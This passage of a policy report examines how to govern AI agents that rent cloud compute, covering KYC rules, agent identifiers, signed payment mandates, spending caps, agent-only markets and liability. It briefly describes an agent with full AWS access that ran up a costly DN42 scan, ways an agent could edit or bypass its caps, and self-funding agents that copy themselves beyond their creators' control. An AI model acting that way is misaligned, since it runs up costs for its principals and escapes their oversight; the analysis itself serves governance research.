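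A large customer can also split a job into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Some bank customers did the same after the US required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, dividing their money among several accounts or days. Cloud companies could compare records to find split jobs, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Splitting a training run is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but independent copies of an agent can run on different clouds without this difficulty.

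### The Commerce Department's rule and the bills in Congress

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small the rental, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have had to certify each year that they complied, though those with a good programme for preventing abuse could have sought an exemption. The checks would also have covered foreigners who own at least 25% of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

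Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model potentially useful for cyberattacks. The department planned to set the technical threshold later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

These checks could have identified a foreign principal behind a one-hour rental. They would not have covered an American principal or detected whether a person or a program was using a verified account. The AWS agent's operator already had an account and a payment card, so an identity check would probably not have changed the bill.

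The bureau estimated that a check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. If between 20 and 1,837 firms each checked 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, the total would be about $78,000 to $71.5 million. Developing and updating the programmes would cost extra.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized providers, called this a vast underestimate. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. At $500 per check, the bureau's own counts of firms and accounts give a total of $1 million to $919 million a year. Banks probably examine customers more thoroughly than a cloud company would need to, and the coalition's members would have had to pay for the checks. But even a one-day delay would stop a new customer from renting a spot machine for the next hour.

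The department does not appear to have finalized the rule. The AGORA database of AI policy documents lists it as proposed but not enacted, in an entry titled *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* that is based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers were based on. The customer checks are based on an earlier order, which Trump issued in January 2021.

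Congress has concentrated on remote access from abroad to advanced chips. The Commerce Department restricts exports of those chips but does not count cloud access as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). Senator McCormick's office (2025) describes a Senate bill to close this gap, and the House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It had not become law by 25 June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

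The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Providers would then need to know more about some foreign customers. The bill would do little about a domestic agent that overspends or bids under two names.

### Identifying the agent

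A cloud company that has verified its customer still doesn't know what software is spending the customer's money. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system. Anyone dealing with the agent could use it to look up information such as which model the agent runs on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also discusses tying an agent's identity to a person or company that is legally responsible for it.

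An auctioneer could demand such an identifier and reject two bids made for the same principal. This would stop a buyer from using two accounts in the GPU auction described earlier, where false-name bidding reduced the payment from $8 to zero. An investigator could also use the identifiers to count how many bidders run on the same model. But the identifiers would not reveal that two real companies had agreed to bid together, or that someone had stolen an identifier.

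Software can check a signature at almost no cost. Most of the cost is in verifying the principal, although one verification could serve many sellers. An identifier is of little use if nobody verifies the principal, as the empty and fake entries in the ERC-8004 registry suggest. Chan and colleagues' identifiers remain a research proposal, and sellers have no general duty to ask for an identifier.

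### Following a signed purchase

In September 2025, Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a way to prove that a principal authorised an agent's purchase. It relies on "mandates", records whose digital signatures reveal any later change. Google designed AP2 mainly for shopping, but a compute seller could use it too.

Suppose a principal wants 100 hours on an H100 by Friday and will pay at most $300. The purchase could go like this:

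1. The agent drafts an "intent mandate" that states the product, the limit and the deadline. The principal reads it on a phone and signs it with a key the agent can't use.
2. The agent asks for offers. A seller returns a signed offer of 100 × $2.77 = $277.
3. The agent sends the seller the mandate. The seller checks the signature, price and date, and can ask the principal to confirm if anything is unclear.
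4. The company that holds the principal's payment details releases them for this purchase.
5. The bank receives a "payment mandate", which states that an agent placed the order while the principal was absent. It can approve the payment or refuse it.

A principal who is present can skip the advance permission and sign the exact offer.

If somebody changes the price from $277 to $377, the seller's signature no longer matches. An order for $320 fails because it exceeds the principal's limit. In a dispute, the bank can see what the principal agreed to. These safeguards don't ensure that the agent chooses well, and the $277 purchase is valid even if another seller would have charged $200.

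Someone also has to track the total spent under each mandate. If an agent shows the same $300 mandate to two sellers, each may see only its own order, which is under the limit, even though the two orders total $554. A wallet company or bank that handles both payments can refuse the second one.

AP2 is an open specification that companies can choose to use. The main burden of adopting it is connecting sellers, wallets and banks to the system. Qu and colleagues name it as one way for machines to start payments without a person, so the records used to restrain an agent could also help it operate alone.

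### Where a spending cap has to sit

A cap is reliable only if the agent has no way to change it and somebody else can refuse the next purchase. Several common arrangements fail one of these conditions:

| Where the limit is | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The agent misreads or ignores them |
| A program on the agent's own machine | The agent edits the program or orders from the seller directly |
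| The cloud account's settings | The agent has administrator access, or the seller stops the machines too late |
| The principal's bank card | The bank refuses to pay, but the principal still owes the money |
| A prepaid balance at the seller | The account refills itself automatically, or the agent has another source of money |

A card limit is a poor cap because most large cloud companies bill after the customer has used the machines. Suppose a card has a $500 limit and an agent rents servers for ten days at $240 a day. The bank can reject the $2,400 bill, but the cloud company can still demand payment from the principal.

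A prepaid balance caps spending if the seller stops the machines when the money runs out. RunPod and Vast.ai, which rent GPUs, sell credit this way. Microsoft's Azure has a hard spending limit for accounts that run on free or monthly credits but, according to its documentation, not for ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts.

Budgets on AWS and Google Cloud mainly send alerts. Customers can set AWS to stop certain machines or remove permissions once spending passes a budget, and they can write a program that switches off billing on Google Cloud. However, both companies' cost figures can arrive hours late. The agent that scanned DN42 cost its operator about $272 an hour, so a 12-hour delay would have added roughly $3,300 to the bill.

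Principals can also limit how fast an agent spends. If its login can run only one $2-an-hour machine at a time, it can't spend more than $48 a day on machines. The agent must not have permission to raise that limit, but in the DN42 case the operator had given it full access to AWS.

These caps cover only the principal's money. An agent that earns its own income could put it in another wallet and open an account elsewhere. To cap that spending, the principal would need to control the wallet, or sellers would have to refuse agents that nobody has vouched for.

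### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask how closely agent markets should connect with the human economy. They call a group of linked agent markets a "sandbox economy", and they call it more "permeable" the more easily events inside it affect the world outside. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by default as companies deploy agents.

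A separate currency for agents is one way to make it less permeable. Suppose agents trade millions of dollars' worth of credits a day, but people may exchange only $10,000 worth for dollars. If the price of credits suddenly collapses, little money can leave before a person examines what happened. The operator could also investigate unusual exchanges, as banks do with unusual transfers.

A completely closed market would be useless, because agents have to buy things from people and ordinary businesses. Every point of exchange with the outside economy lets some risk through, and human checks cause delays. No single company controls how permeable the whole system is. If one marketplace restricts outside exchange and another does not, traders may use the second.

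The market's software can enforce other restrictions. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which rules on trust, location and access limit how much of each service the market can allocate. For example, a provider whose trust score is too low gets no work. The limits are useful only if the trust scores are accurate.

### An auction with equal budgets

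Tomašev and colleagues take their idea of equal budgets from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources in an auction where everybody has equal purchasing power. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose a student and a company want GPU time. There are ten hours for sale tonight and ten tomorrow, and each user receives 100 credits. These are the values of an hour to each user in dollars:

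| | Tonight | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Student | $3 | $1 |
| Company | $5 | $3 |

The auctioneer adjusts the prices until users want exactly the hours available, which happens at 12.5 credits for an hour tonight and 7.5 for an hour tomorrow. The student spends all 100 credits on eight hours tonight. The company spends 25 credits on the other two hours tonight and 75 on all ten hours tomorrow.

Neither envies the other. The student values their own hours at 8 × $3 = $24 and the company's at 2 × $3 + 10 × $1 = $16. The company values each set of hours at $40.

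If they bid dollars instead, the company wins everything:

| | Equal credits | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Student's hours | 8 | 0 |
| Company's hours | 12 | 20 |
| Value to the student | $24 | $0 |
| Value to the company | $40 | $80 |
| Total value | $64 | $80 |
| Seller's revenue | No dollars | $40 |

The dollar auction charges the highest losing bid for each night. It creates $16 more value in total, but the student gets nothing. Some of the difference may reflect the student's smaller income rather than less important work, which is a reason to consider equal budgets. But credits bring in no dollars, so somebody still has to pay for the machines. The early computational markets that used play money had the same problem.

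### Resale, extra accounts and better bidders

The effect of equal budgets may not last beyond the auction if users can trade. The company values tonight's hours at $5 each and the student values them at $3, so the student could sell all eight to the company for $4 each. The student would receive $32 and each would be $8 better off, but the company would again have all the computing. This is a good result if the purpose is to help the student, but if it is to give students access to compute, the operator has to forbid resale and stop people from making the same trade privately.

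Extra accounts do more damage. If the company opens a second account and receives another 100 credits, it has twice the student's budget. Prices rise by half, and the student can afford only 5.3 hours. With these numbers, the student gets

16 ÷ total number of accounts

hours. If the company has ten accounts, there are 11 in total and the student gets about an hour and a half. The operator therefore has to verify that each budget belongs to a different person or company, which brings back the costs of identity checks. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agent markets may need credentials, registration and monitoring.

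Differences in skill also make equal budgets unequal in practice. If the student's agent divides the credits evenly between the two nights, it buys four hours tonight and 6.7 tomorrow, which are worth $18.67 to the student instead of $24. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals, and warn that the gap could grow because agents may negotiate so often. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would be left out altogether.

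This proposal to give agents equal budgets has not been put into practice. Google's internal auction used a special currency and worked for several months, but it did not give every team the same budget.

### When an agent's purchase binds its principal

Under current law, a principal usually has to pay for what its agent orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A federal law also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person the contract binds. A principal who gives an agent the keys to a cloud account will find it hard to deny that the agent's orders are attributable to them. AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill, but it may not have been legally required to.

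Responsibility is harder to assign when a trade results from a mistake. In 2017, a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading program owned by B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known, since the program could only follow the programmer's instructions. That test may not work well for a language model, because its developer can't predict each purchase.

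The United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to adopt, includes another rule. A seller may not rely on an automated action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this. Under this rule, AWS could probably still have charged for five large servers, because many customers order them deliberately. A seller that accepted an agent's offer of $2,000 for a $2 rental would have a weaker case.

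### Who pays for harm

When an agent harms someone else, courts generally look for a person or company to hold responsible. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a Florida judge let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

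The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so a principal with an unexpected cloud bill would have to rely on other law.

These rules work only if there is someone to sue. Qu and colleagues note that a self-funding agent may change its methods, launch copies of itself and keep running after its creator has lost control or disappeared. They expect legal penalties to reduce the number of such agents but not eliminate them, so they also want sellers to watch for unusual automated purchases of machines and make fully automated buying harder.

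### Should an agent be able to own things?

No legal system treats AI software as an independent legal person, according to Qu and colleagues. They discuss a limited form of legal personality, similar to a company's, that would let a court sue an agent, fine it or seize its funds. The agent might also have to carry insurance or deposit a bond. These measures are meant to give victims something to claim against when no responsible person can be found.

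The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that AI systems with rights to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. Their argument depends on AI systems having lasting aims of their own, which the incidents described earlier do not establish. Owning property would also let a capable agent buy compute beyond any budget its principal had set.

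Critics worry that people would use such agents to avoid paying for harm. Suppose a job would earn a principal $1,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $20,000 of damage to someone else. The expected damage is $2,000, so a principal that has to pay for it should refuse the job. But if only the agent is liable and its wallet holds $500, the expected payment falls to $50, and the principal comes out $950 ahead on average.

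Qu and colleagues therefore also want to keep the people who enable an agent or profit from it liable. A $20,000 bond would also cover the damage, though many small businesses could not afford one. Seizing funds requires somebody with the power to do it, such as the issuer of USDC, but many other cryptocurrencies have no issuer that can freeze them.

Some US states have already taken a side. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

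### Small firms and private data

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that identity checks would hurt small providers most. The Bureau of Industry and Security's figures partly support this, since it expected each provider to spend at least $4,872 a year on updating its programme. A provider with 100 new accounts a year would pay about $49 per account, more than the check itself costs. A provider with 100,000 would pay about 40 cents per account even at the bureau's highest estimate, $39,624. The bureau would have let small firms adopt another provider's programme, which could reduce the difference.

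Egan and Heim propose a threshold so high that it affects only large, well-funded companies. This protects small firms, but it also exempts the small rentals that agents are most likely to make.

The privacy objection extends to American customers, even though the rule isn't aimed at them. A provider can't tell that a customer is American without checking, so the coalition expects providers to collect documents from everybody. Storing passports would make a provider a more attractive target for thieves. The coalition also thinks the proposed rule is vague enough to cover blogging platforms.

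A reusable credential would reduce how much data sellers hold. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a trusted organisation checks a person once and gives them a digital credential. The person can then prove to each website that they are a real, distinct person, using a different pseudonym for each. An auctioneer could use this to limit each person to one account without learning their name. However, the issuer would gain a good deal of power, and some people would sell or lend their credentials.

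It is also uncertain how much crime the checks would prevent. The coalition quotes a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee, which concluded that the checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of US computing. ITIF, a think tank, shares the government's aim but expects its solutions to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). Experienced criminals can use stolen identities or foreign providers.

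Supporters can point to banking, where reporting rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, according to Egan and Heim. But more reports are weak evidence of less crime, and customers also became more evasive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

Principals who mainly fear a large bill don't need this personal data, because a prepaid balance limits the loss no matter who owns the account. Sellers that fear false-name bidding can't replace it as easily, because they need some way to tell whether two accounts belong to the same buyer.
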